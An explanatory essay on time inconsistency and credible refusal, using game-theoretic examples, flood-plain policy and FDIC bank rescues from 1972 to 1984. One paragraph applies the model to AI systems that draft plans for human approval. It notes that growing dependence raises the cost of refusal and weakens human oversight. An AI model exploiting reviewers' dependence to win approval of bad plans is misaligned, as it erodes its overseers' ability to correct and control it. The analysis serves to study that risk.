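# Why promises to refuse fail once refusal is costly: bank bailouts and the review of AI-drafted plans

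## How a promise to refuse loses its force

Time inconsistency occurs when the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. A common example is a government's vow never to pay ransom. Refusing looks right when the government makes the vow, because large payments encourage more kidnapping. But once someone is taken hostage, paying looks right, because that person's life is at stake now and the effect on future kidnappers is distant. Kidnappers can follow the same reasoning, and if they expect the government to pay, the vow won't deter them. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, which uses the ransom example, defines the problem as one where a future policymaker has both the means and a motive to break the commitment.

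The same trouble can arise wherever one party drafts proposals and another decides on them. The proposer is whoever drafts the plan or makes the request, such as a bank asking for public money, a company, or an AI system. The reviewer is the person or body who can approve or refuse it. The fallback outcome is what happens after a refusal; for example, the bank closes, last year's budget carries over, or the work stops. The cost of refusal is how much the reviewer, or the public it serves, loses if the fallback outcome happens.

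Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed how much power a bad fallback gives the proposer. Their proposer is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and is the only one who can propose a figure. Voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level already fixed by law, perhaps last year's budget or zero. When that level is below the median voter's ideal budget, lowering it further lets the official get a larger budget approved. Voters accept more spending than they wanted because rejecting the proposal would leave the school with hardly any money.

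A rule change in Oregon made it possible to test this. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected the proposed levy often fell back to very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Rejecting a levy now put less school funding at risk, so voters did not have to become more stubborn to refuse.

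A reviewer that cannot make refusal less damaging may announce that it will refuse anyway. The announcement helps only if it is a credible refusal, one that others expect the reviewer to carry out because it will still prefer to refuse or can no longer avoid refusing. A commitment device is an advance arrangement that removes a later choice or penalizes breaking the promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, makes the same distinction between commitment and credibility. Commitment concerns the options an actor has left, while credibility concerns what others believe about those options, so a reviewer can have one without the other.

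### An approval decision with numbers

Suppose a proposer can send either a good plan or a bad one. The proposer may send the bad plan without malice, because it takes less work to draft or because it leaves the proposer with more income or control at the reviewer's expense. The payoffs are as follows, where c is the cost of refusal.

| What happens | Reviewer gets | Proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
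| Reviewer approves a good plan | 10 | 3 |
| Reviewer approves a bad plan | −20 | 8 |
| Reviewer refuses | −c | 0 |

We assume for now that the reviewer can tell a good plan from a bad one by reading it, that the proposer knows all these numbers, and that the two meet only once. We can solve such a problem by starting with the last decision and reasoning backwards.

If c = 5, a reviewer who receives a bad plan gets −20 from approving it and −5 from refusing it, so the reviewer refuses. The proposer foresees this. It would get 0 from sending a bad plan and 3 from sending a good one, so it sends the good plan. The reviewer approves it and gets 10.

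When c = 30, the reviewer gets −20 from approving a bad plan and −30 from refusing it, so the reviewer approves. The proposer foresees this, sends the bad plan and gets 8. The reviewer's choice switches at c = 20, where the two options are equally bad. Announcing that "we will refuse bad plans" makes no difference whether c is above or below 20. At c = 5 the proposer expects refusal anyway, and at c = 30 it does not believe the announcement.

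Suppose instead that the reviewer at c = 30 has committed beforehand to refuse any bad plan, and the proposer knows this. A bad plan now brings the proposer 0, so it sends the good one. The reviewer gets 10 instead of −20 and never has to refuse anything. Schelling (1956) described this kind of threat in *An Essay on Bargaining*. The person making it has no wish to carry it out, before or after the event, but has a reason to be bound to it, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end".

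A promise to refuse can work without being perfectly binding. If the proposer thinks refusal has probability r, a bad plan is worth 8(1 − r) to it, against a sure 3 for a good one, so it switches to the good plan once r passes 5/8. On these numbers, a promise that the proposer believes at two chances in three works as well as an unbreakable one, while a promise it only half believes fails completely. Small losses of credibility may therefore have no effect until r falls below 5/8, when the proposer switches to the bad plan.

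### Why a better reviewer does not solve it

When c = 30, the reviewer loses 20 by approving the bad plan and would lose 30 by refusing it, so approving is the better choice at that moment rather than a sign of weakness.

This separates the problem from weakness of will, where people also use commitment devices. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reviews ways people hold themselves to their own plans, such as cutting up credit cards, keeping no alcohol in the house, or going to a motel room for the day to write. These all guard against the person's own later conduct. Bryan and colleagues deliberately leave out devices meant to influence somebody else, such as the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which nobody wants to set off and which exists to deter an attack. A binding promise to refuse is like the doomsday machine because it is meant to influence someone else,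 the proposer.

The reviewer in the example knows every number in the table, so ignorance does not explain the result either. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the paper that founded the economic theory of the subject, insisted that their result requires neither ignorance nor short-sightedness on the policymaker's part. It does not require corruption either, since, as Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, bad outcomes can follow even when a perfectly benevolent government serves a population of identical households. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel award, likewise traces the problem to neither a conflict of aims between government and citizens nor unforeseen shocks. In the approval example, the proposer and the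 reviewer have different aims, but the reviewer wants the same things as the public it serves, and the public still gets the bad plan.

So replacing the reviewer with a wiser or more honest one changes nothing at c = 30. It may make matters worse, because a reviewer who cares more about the people a refusal would hurt has a higher c. A threat to refuse is more believable from a callous or stubborn reviewer. Schelling observed that in bargaining generally, a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

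Bad approvals often have other causes. Stokey thinks that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure by interest groups, not from time inconsistency. The example suggests a rough way to tell the cases apart. A reviewer whose only problem is time inconsistency reliably refuses bad plans while c is low and approves them once c is high, whereas a corrupt or incompetent reviewer approves them even when c is low.

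### Ways to be bound, and ways out

Schelling's main example is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. Saying "not a cent over $16,000" achieves little. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. To make the refusal credible, the buyer only has to show the seller the bet.

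Other devices in Schelling's essay come closer to a reviewer's position. A principal can send an agent with instructions that nobody can alter in time. A government can negotiate under a statute when the legislature will not meet again before the deadline. Someone who faces many similar negotiations can stake a reputation on each one, so that giving way in one would mean giving way in all of them. At Yale, where Schelling taught, a rule barred instructors from changing a course grade once they had recorded it, so there was little reason to threaten them.

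The house sale also shows how such commitments can be cancelled. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the third party declines, the seller will let the house go at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Schelling concludes that a contract of this kind mostly shifts the negotiation to someone else, and holds only to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has little reason to concede. This is a serious limit for a reviewer. A binding promise cuts the proposer's payoff from 8 to 3, so the proposer has a motive to get it cancelled, and whoever can waive it may fear the fallback outcome as much as the reviewer does. Money and Banking finds this weakness in laws that forbid bank rescues, which a frightened legislature can repeal in a crisis.

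The proposer must also be able to see the commitment device. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They let the responder hand the decision to a delegate. When the proposer could not observe the delegation, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a low offer. A hidden commitment can therefore leave the reviewer worse off than no commitment at all.

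Even people with a reliable way to commit to refusing may not use it fully. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let responders commit to rejecting certain proposals before any offer arrived. A responder who alone has this power faces the same incentives as the proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game. The responders used it to their advantage, but demanded less than proposers usually do in that game and less than theory predicts. This is weak evidence about institutions, because splitting money in an experiment is quite different from running a regulator. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a reviewer able to bind itself will do so fully.

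An institution's structure can sometimes bind it without any promise. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) modelled lenders who cannot identify unprofitable projects at the start. By the time a project's quality shows, the lenders may have sunk so much into it that continuing is better than writing it off, so the sunk money has the same effect as a high c. Spreading credit across many lenders makes it possible to commit to refusing a second round of funding, and entrepreneurs with poor projects then do not start them. Dewatripont and Maskin also argue that this arrangement puts too much weight on short-term returns. A barrier against rescuing bad projects can also block sound ones that look bad for a while.

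### What binding costs when plans go wrong honestly

In the approval example, the bound reviewer gets its 10 without ever having to refuse a plan, because a proposer who means to send a good plan always succeeds. Real proposers make mistakes. Let p be the probability that a plan meant to be good turns out bad. The bound reviewer must refuse such a plan too, and lose c.

At c = 30, a binding promise to refuse still changes what the proposer does. If it aims for a good plan, it gets 3 with probability 1 − p, which is better than the certain 0 from a deliberately bad one. The reviewer then gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −30 with probability p, an average of 10 − 40p. If the promise isn't binding, the proposer deliberately sends a bad plan and the reviewer gets −20. The reviewer is therefore better off with a binding promise when p is below 0.75, because 10 − 40p is then greater than −20.

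Two plans in three could fail by accident and the reviewer would still do better bound than free. But this holds only if the proposer would have exploited an unbound reviewer. If the proposer instead ignores the threat and always aims at a good plan, the unbound reviewer gets 10 from each plan that succeeds and approves the failures at −20 each, for an average of 10 − 30p, where p is the share of plans that fail. The bound reviewer still gets 10 − 40p. In this case binding deters nothing and increases the loss from each honest failure from 20 to 30.

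| Chance of honest error, p | Bound reviewer | Unbound, proposer exploits the high c | Unbound, proposer ignores the threat and aims at a good plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6 | −20 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −20 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| 0.75 | −20 | −20 | −12.5 |

If the proposer sends bad plans whatever happens, the bound reviewer again does worse, with −30 compared with −20 for the unbound reviewer. A commitment helps only by changing what the proposer sends, so it does only harm when it cannot change that. The same condition appears in Kydland and Prescott's model, where the best plan and the step-by-step choice no longer conflict if later policy has no effect on earlier decisions.

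A reviewer often does not know which sort of proposer it faces. Suppose a proposer exploits a high c with probability q, and otherwise aims at good plans whatever the value of c. At c = 30, binding leaves the reviewer better off on average when q is greater than p/(3(1 − p)). If one plan in ten fails despite honest effort (p = 0.1), this threshold is about 4 proposers in 100. If half fail (p = 0.5), it is a third of proposers.

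The cost of refusal also matters. For any c above 20, and a proposer that does respond, binding is worthwhile while p is below 30/(10 + c). This limit is 0.75 at c = 30, 0.1 at c = 290, and 0.01 at c = 2,990. When refusal would be a catastrophe, a very small rate of honest error is enough to make a rigid promise do more harm than good. Hammond and colleagues give the extreme example of the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation credible by leaving little chance to override it, which also left little chance to correct a false alarm.

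The case for binding is stronger if the proposer can choose how bad its plan is. The example allows a single bad plan, which loses the reviewer 20 however large c is. Romer and Rosenthal's official could choose any budget, and asked for as much as the voters would accept. If a proposer can likewise tailor its plan, and gains more the worse the plan is for the reviewer, it will push the reviewer's loss almost up to c. The unbound reviewer then gets about −c. The bound one gets −c only when an honest error occurs, and 10 otherwise, so binding is better at any error rate below 100%. Whether a large c favors binding or not binding thus depends a good deal on how freely the proposer can shape its plan.

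An AI system that drafts plans for human approval is a proposer, and the cost of refusal, c, rises as people depend more on its plans. Hammond and colleagues warn that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee control, because people tend to defer to automated advice. If c is high enough, even a reviewer without that bias would approve a bad plan. Binding the reviewer to refuse bad plans could help if the prospect of refusal changes what the system drafts, for instance because its developer trains it on which plans reviewers accept. It would only add to the damage if all the bad plans are mistakes that the prospect of refusal would not prevent.

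## Houses on a flood plain and the case for rules

Kydland and Prescott illustrated time inconsistency with a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. The government would like people to believe that it will never pay for dams and levees there, because they would then live elsewhere and not need them. But people can work out that once enough of them have built houses, the government will prefer protecting the houses to letting them flood. So they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers then puts up the dams and levees.

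Suppose 100 families would each gain $20,000 from living on the plain rather than elsewhere. Floods would cost each unprotected house $80,000, and a levee for the whole plain would cost taxpayers $5 million. A family that expects no levee stays away, since it would lose a net $60,000. But once all 100 houses are standing, refusing the levee would mean $8 million of damage, so the government spends the $5 million. The families gain $2 million in total and the taxpayers lose $5 million, so the country is $3 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

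On these numbers, the levee is worth building only for at least 63 houses. A family that expected to be alone on the plain would not build a house there, because nobody would build a levee for one house. Each house adds $80,000 to the cost of refusal, so the government's promise to refuse becomes less credible as more people move in.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's decision is the best one available at that point, given past choices and assuming that the government will make its later decisions in the same way. By this definition, building the levee is consistent and the promise never to build it is not, so a consistent policy can be a bad one.

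Their two-period model identifies what the consistent policy leaves out. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's decisions in the first and second periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) the welfare of society. People make their first choice with both policies in mind, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second choice also depends on their first, so x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). On the flood plain, x₁ is the amount of building and π₂ is the amount of flood protection. By the second period the houses already exist, and the government increases protection until a little more would bring no further gain:

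∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The first term is the effect of protection through what people do afterward, and the second is its direct effect, including its cost. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would use a longer condition:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

Here ∂X₁/∂π₂ is how much more people build when they expect more protection. The bracket is the effect of that extra building on welfare, both directly and through later behavior. On the flood plain, expected protection increases building and the extra building does harm, so the added term is negative. The best policy to announce therefore includes less protection than the government will later want to provide. In the second period, the government drops this term because it can no longer change how much people built.

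Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but if inventors expected that, they would invent less. Economists ask how long patents should last, and few people would propose cancelling each patent as soon as the invention appears.

Kydland and Prescott's inflation example had more influence on policy. Employers and workers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government that wants lower unemployment is therefore tempted to create extra inflation. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages from the start. The country ends up with more inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices.

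### What happens on real flood plains

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, partly to reduce the amount of property exposed to floods and limit the cost to taxpayers, but it also wanted the insurance to be affordable. *Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, says the law makes the program charge premiums that do not fully reflect the risk. In December 2022, 66% of policies had a discount. The program has borrowed about $38.5 billion from the Treasury since 2005. It also cannot reject a house for being too risky, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*.

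Congress has loosened limits on the program under pressure. In October 2017 it cancelled $16 billion of the program's debt, which let the program pay claims from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*). By March 2026 the debt was back up to $22.525 billion (Congressional Research Service, *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority*, 2026). Congress also ordered a phase-out of premium subsidies in 2012 but restored some of them in 2014 (United Policyholders, *GAO issues dire report on national flood insurance program*).

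The 2014 reversal is the closest of these to Kydland and Prescott's story, because Congress announced one policy and then found it too painful to carry out. But lobbying by homeowners could have produced the same reversal. It is also hard to say how much building the cheap insurance has caused. Cackley reports that the number of repeatedly flooded properties that nobody has bought out, raised or otherwise protected grew from about 131,000 in 2009 to 227,000 in 2026, but some of that growth may come from older houses flooding again.

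The German state of Bavaria made a more explicit promise to refuse, announcing that from July 2019 it would stop giving emergency aid for damage that owners could have insured against. Severe floods followed in June 2024, and within days the state cabinet approved quick payments to households and businesses. The finance ministry explained in a parliamentary paper (Bayerischer Landtag, 2024) that the state would not abandon anyone whom the flood had left in existential need.

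The payments were small, however. Households had received €31.4 million by early October, according to a later paper of the Bayerischer Landtag (2024), while preliminary estimates put uninsured damage in Bavaria at nearly €1.8 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second is not limited to households. Even so, although Bavaria broke its promise, it left most of the loss with the people who suffered it. Owners could not count on full compensation, so they still had a reason to insure.

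Congress has kept to a stricter refusal for more than forty years. The Coastal Barrier Resources Act of 1982 bars most new federal spending, including flood insurance, disaster relief and infrastructure, on designated stretches of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. People may still build there at their own expense. Druckenmiller, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied these areas in *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation*. According to Araullo's summary, *CBRA law of 1982 worked in curbing development in climate risk zones*, development was 83% less dense inside them than in comparable places, and 37% denser in neighboring areas. Flood damage also fell.

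An earlier study compared the designated areas with land just outside their boundaries and found development rates more than 75% lower inside. But officials may have drawn the boundaries around existing buildings, and if construction moved next door, the comparison would exaggerate the law's effect. Druckenmiller and colleagues instead used machine learning to find stretches of coast that officials could have designated in 1982 but did not, and compared the designated areas with those. Their results are fairly strong evidence that people build less when the government withdraws its support. We can't tell how much of the effect came from the threat to withhold disaster relief, because the same law also withdrew money for roads and utilities.

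Congress also first applied the law to relatively undeveloped coast (Carrier Management, 2024), where few owners stood to lose if it refused aid. Fewer people then built there, so refusing aid probably stayed easy. In November 2024 Congress renewed the law and added another 294,000 acres, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Coastal Barrier Protection Informs Adaptation Strategies*. The flood insurance program, by contrast, has about 4.6 million policies, and withdrawing its support would hurt people who already rely on it.

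### Banning the building

The obvious remedy in the flood-plain example is a law against building there. If there are no houses, the government never has to decide whether to protect them. The equivalent for a reviewer is to prevent dependence on a proposer's plans, so that refusal still does little harm. But a ban also stops people who would have built at their own risk and asked for nothing.

Somebody also has to enforce a ban on building in the flood plain. In the United States, state and local governments make most decisions about land use, while federal programs pay for part of the flood damage. A town that lets people build collects the property tax and can leave some of the losses to taxpayers elsewhere, so it may have little reason to enforce a ban that would benefit the country as a whole.

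A ban on new building also doesn't deal with houses that are already there. The federal government pays states and towns to buy and demolish these houses, at an average federal cost of $136,000 per property in 2008–2014, according to Cackley. A purchase usually takes at least two or three years, and the owner can decline. From 1989 to 2025, federal grants paid to remove or protect only 12,972 repeatedly flooded properties, far fewer than the number still at risk.

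### Reputation

Robert Barro and David Gordon argued in 1983 that a policymaker with no binding rule may still keep a promise if it faces the same decision repeatedly. In *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, Chari (1988) describes how the public trusts the policymaker until it breaks its word and expects the worst afterward. Breaking the promise brings a gain now, but the policymaker loses the benefits of trust in every later period.

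We can work this out for the approval example, where the reviewer gets 10 from a good plan, −20 from a bad one and −c from refusing. Suppose a bad plan has arrived. If the reviewer refuses it, all later plans will be good. If the reviewer approves it, all later plans will be bad, and the reviewer will approve those too. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that the reviewer gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. Its totals are then:

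- Refuse: −c + 10δ/(1 − δ)
- Approve: −20/(1 − δ)

Refusing is at least as good when δ ≥ (c − 20)/(c + 10).

| Cost of refusal, c | Lowest discount factor at which refusing pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 0.75 |
| 320 | 0.91 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 |

At c = 30, even a very impatient reviewer will refuse in order to protect its reputation. At c = 320, a reviewer will refuse only if it cares about the next round almost as much as this one. Concern for reputation is therefore least likely to make a reviewer refuse when refusal would be catastrophic.

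The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be no next round, since an official may be about to leave office, for example. If the reviewer is otherwise perfectly patient, refusing is still worthwhile at c = 30 even if each decision has a 75% chance of being the last. At c = 320, a 10% chance is too high. Long gaps between decisions also lower the discount factor. For a government that discounts the future at 3% a year and faces a major flood once in thirty years, δ is only about 0.4, which is high enough to make refusal worthwhile at c = 30 but not at c = 50.

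Honest mistakes make reputation harder to maintain. Suppose the reviewer must also refuse plans that went wrong by accident, because outsiders cannot tell the difference. If one plan in twenty goes wrong this way, the patience threshold at c = 320 rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. If one in ten does, no amount of patience is enough, because the reviewer would average −23 a round by keeping its word, which is worse than approving bad plans forever.

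The calculation also assumes that c is constant. With δ = 0.9, refusing is worthwhile as long as c is no higher than 290. Suppose c is 30 today, but everyone knows that growing dependence will push it permanently above 290 on a certain date. After that date the reviewer will approve bad plans whatever it did before. In the last round before the date, it therefore has no reputation worth protecting and approves a bad plan. The same reasoning applies to the round before that, and so on back to the point where c first went above 20. Chari finds a similar result in models of taxation and government debt. A government that cannot bind itself can sometimes sustain the best policy if there is no final period, but not if everyone knows when the end will come. Uncertainty about the date would help, because the reviewer would still have some chance of benefiting from its reputation.

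Reputation also depends on what other people believe, which the reviewer does not control. Chari points out that the public has to change its expectations abruptly after even a small departure from the promised policy. People may take a government's sensible adjustment as the end of the old policy. Yuan, Miller and Chen (2006), in *The Making of Optimal and Consistent Policy*, object that repeated games have many equilibria, including some where trust lasts and others where it never forms, and that theory does not reliably predict which one people will settle on.

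The public must also be able to see whether the policymaker has kept its word. Stokey compares a central bank that promises a certain exchange rate, which anyone can check, with one that promises a certain rate of money growth, which in the model people can only infer from inflation. In the second case, bad luck can look like a broken promise, and trust sometimes collapses even though the bank did what it said. A reviewer faces the same risk, but can also break a promise without anyone noticing. If outsiders cannot tell that a plan is bad, approving it does no immediate damage to the reviewer's reputation, so the reviewer has less reason to refuse.

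### Appointing someone stricter

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government should hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a formula that makes the idea easy to follow. Without commitment, inflation settles at

α(1 − k)u*/γ

where u* is the normal rate of unemployment, k is the fraction of that rate that the policymaker aims for (less than 1), α is how strongly surprise inflation reduces unemployment, and γ is the weight the policymaker gives to inflation. Appointing someone with twice the γ halves the inflation, and average unemployment stays the same. But inflation never reaches zero this way, and Yuan and colleagues list this as a weakness of Rogoff's remedy. A very strict central banker will also do too little to help when an unexpected shock throws people out of work.

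The Academy cites research across countries and over time that supports the view that such reforms to central banks can reduce inflation without raising average unemployment. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom all drew on this literature when they reformed their central banks. However, refusing to create a little extra inflation usually does much less harm than letting a town flood, so these successes provide little evidence about refusals that would do great harm.

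In the approval example, a reviewer that counts the harm from a bad plan double will refuse until c reaches 40 instead of 20. To refuse at c = 320, it would have to count the harm more than sixteen times over. If a plan then failed because of an honest mistake, the public would lose 320 from the refusal instead of the 20 it would have lost from approval. The public would have good reason to want the reviewer overruled, and the proposer would know that.

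Carl Walsh suggested in 1995 that a contract could penalize the central banker for missing the inflation target. Yuan and colleagues note that the right penalty removes the whole inflation bias in the model. But someone must be willing to impose the penalty afterward, perhaps on an official who broke the rule to prevent a disaster.

### Discretion and escape clauses

The main argument for discretion is that nobody can write a rule for everything that might happen. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, give the example of a river that seldom floods but one year sweeps away houses whose owners had no reason to expect it. Under a rule of "no flood relief, period", the owners get nothing, while officials with discretion can help them. A rule can allow some variation, for instance by limiting relief to 10% of a house's value before the flood, but whoever writes it must still anticipate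 the relevant cases. The Royal Swedish Academy makes the same point about monetary policy, where a fixed rule can cause such large swings in output that discretion would do better.

Relief does little harm after such an unexpected flood. If nobody thought about floods when they built, the prospect of relief did not affect how much they built, so the extra term in Kydland and Prescott's condition is zero.

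Discretion is more dangerous when a shortsighted government might hold power. Stokey models a country where farsighted and shortsighted governments alternate at random. If the shortsighted type is likely enough to hold power, a simple rule can be worth having, because it restrains that type a great deal and changes the farsighted type's policy only slightly. Kydland and Prescott also preferred simple rules, partly because everyone can see when a government breaks one. They suggested that Congress could legislate rules for taxes, spending and the money supply that would take effect only after two years, so that a government could not change policy on the spur of the moment. But they would have allowed faster changes in emergencies, when a promise to refuse is hardest to keep.

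In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of this problem, the government appoints a strict central banker but can still overrule the banker by accepting a loss. In normal times, the loss is large enough that the government leaves the banker alone. After an extreme shock, the government would accept the loss, and the banker, knowing this, gives way far enough to avoid being overruled. This gives the commitment an escape clause, so it holds against ordinary temptations but bends in a real crisis.

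Suppose the reviewer loses an extra 50 for approving a bad plan, perhaps because it has to explain itself publicly or the responsible official has to resign. Approving now brings −70 instead of −20, so the reviewer refuses bad plans as long as c is below 70. This solves the problem at c = 30. At c = 320 the reviewer still approves, and a proposer who foresees this sends the bad plan. An extra penalty above 300 would prevent that, but the reviewer would then also refuse at c = 320 when the plan had failed because of an honest mistake.

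In Lohmann's model the shocks come from outside, so nobody can cause one in order to use the exception. But if enough people build on a flood plain, they create the emergency that makes the government help them. An escape clause that applies whenever refusal becomes too costly gives a proposer a reason to increase dependence. Tying the exception to something the proposer cannot influence is safer. Buol and Vaughan suggest that an official with a reputation for keeping promises could pay for relief after a once-in-a-millennium flood without setting off a rush to build. This works because building more houses does not make such a flood more likely.

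## The essentiality rule and American bank rescues, 1972 to 1984

From 1950, American law let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that insures bank deposits, keep a failing bank open only if the bank was "essential to provide adequate banking service in the community". The FDIC did not use this power for two decades, then used it six times between 1971 and 1984, the last time for the seventh-largest bank in the country.

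The failing bank is the proposer here, since it needs the money, and the FDIC is the reviewer. Nurisso and Prescott (2017), in *Origins of Too-Big-to-Fail Policy*, describe the FDIC's three options:

- **Payoff.** The FDIC closed the bank, paid depositors up to the insurance limit and sold off the bank's assets. People with larger deposits had to wait for a share of the proceeds and could lose money. This was the fallback outcome.
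- **Sale.** The FDIC paid a healthy bank to take over the failing one. The buyer usually took on all the deposits, so large depositors lost nothing.
- **Bailout.** The FDIC put in loans or capital and the bank stayed open.

The law required a payoff unless a sale was cheaper, but the FDIC preferred sales and arranged them in about 72% of commercial bank failures between 1970 and 1984. Large depositors therefore often escaped losses even when the FDIC did not rescue the bank. The essentiality rule mattered mainly when there was no buyer.

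The House Banking Committee's *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985), a staff report on the largest of the rescues, traces the rule to the Federal Reserve, which feared that the FDIC might hand out aid too freely. Congress never defined "community". A former FDIC research director recalled an oral tradition at the agency that the rule was for cases where the only bank in a small rural town was failing. Rescuing such a bank would give a big-city bank little reason to expect the same.

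### How "community" grew

The first rescue was of Unity Bank, a small Black-owned bank in Boston that had about $11 million in assets when it ran into trouble in 1971. FDIC officials feared that its failure might set off riots. Boston had plenty of other banks, so to call Unity essential, the FDIC defined its community as the city's African Americans, who had no other minority-owned bank nearby. The FDIC lent Unity $1.5 million and eventually recovered $200,000.

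Irvine Sprague, an FDIC director who later wrote the memoir *Bailout*, saw that helping Unity would make it harder to refuse the much larger Bank of the Commonwealth in Detroit, which also served a Black community. William Camp, another member of the board, predicted "many more, possibly an uncontrollable flood". The board approved the loan anyway.

The FDIC rescued Commonwealth in 1972. The bank had about $1.2 billion in assets and had bought long-term municipal bonds, hoping that interest rates would fall. Rates rose instead, and the bonds lost much of their value. The FDIC wanted to sell the bank, but Michigan barred out-of-state buyers, and Detroit's three largest banks already held 77% of the city's deposits. Sprague thought that selling Commonwealth, which held another 10%, to one of them would leave too little competition. The Federal Reserve argued that one large failure would bring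 down other banks, and its chairman, Arthur Burns, telephoned Sprague several times to urge him to vote for the rescue.

The FDIC found Commonwealth essential for three reasons: it served Detroit's Black community, it added to competition in Detroit and the upper Great Lakes, and closing it would hurt public confidence in the nation's banks. The first reason followed the Unity decision, but the third could apply to almost any large bank. The FDIC lent up to $60 million and made the shareholders absorb $37.6 million of losses.

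Franklin National, a New York bank with about $5 billion in assets, got help in 1974 without any finding that it was essential. The essentiality rule restricted only the FDIC, so the Federal Reserve could keep a bank open without such a finding. Franklin had lost heavily on currency trades and hidden the losses, and potential buyers could not tell how much more the trades might lose. The German bank Herstatt had just failed, disrupting currency payments, and regulators did not want to add to the turmoil. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent Franklin $1.7 billion over five months and took over its currency positions, after which the FDIC found a buyer. Meanwhile, many large depositors withdrew their money. Nurisso and Prescott call this a partial bailout.

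The FDIC also stretched the rule for two smaller banks. It lent $10 million to a South Carolina bank in 1974 to gain time to find a buyer, although Sprague later admitted that the bank was not essential. In 1976 it rescued Farmers' Bank of Delaware, where the state government kept its money and owned nearly half the shares. Sprague explained that the finding of essentiality really applied to the state.

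By 1980, a bank's size was nearly enough for the FDIC to find it essential. First Pennsylvania, with more than $8 billion in assets, had made bad loans and then the same bet on interest rates as Commonwealth. State law again barred out-of-state buyers. Mellon was the only Pennsylvania bank large enough to take it over, and the combined bank would have held 26% of the state's banking assets. The FDIC found First Pennsylvania essential mainly because of its size and the danger to financial stability. The FDIC lent $325 million, 27 banks lent another $175 million, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia provided a $1 billion credit line.

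William Isaac, then an FDIC director, had argued for a payoff, asking "how else do you maintain discipline in the marketplace?", but he voted for the rescue. First Pennsylvania later repaid its loans in full, so the direct cost was small. If the rescue did greater harm, it was by leading other banks and their lenders to expect rescues too.

### Penn Square and Seafirst

In July 1982 the FDIC refused to rescue Penn Square, an Oklahoma City bank with $484 million in assets that had made reckless loans to oil and gas drillers. Penn Square had sold shares in many of these loans to larger banks, including about $1 billion to Continental Illinois in Chicago and $400 million to Seafirst in Seattle. The Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, wanted a sale or a bailout to protect those banks. The FDIC instead closed Penn Square and paid the insured depositors.

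Penn Square appeared to have committed fraud, and any bank that took it over might have faced billions of dollars in claims from the banks that had bought its loans. No other bank would take that risk, and the FDIC couldn't show that a sale would cost less than a payoff. In *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank* (1984), Isaac, by then the FDIC's chairman, gave Congress another reason not to sell Penn Square. A sale might have rescued Continental and Seafirst from the results of their own careless lending.

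Nurisso and Prescott add that the FDIC could hardly have called Penn Square essential when Oklahoma City had 36 other banks. But Boston and Detroit, where the FDIC had declared banks essential, had other banks too. The wording of the law seems to have prevented a rescue only when the FDIC already had strong reasons to refuse one. Penn Square therefore shows that the FDIC could close a bank when rescuing it looked more expensive, but it is weak evidence on whether the FDIC could do so when closing the bank looked worse.

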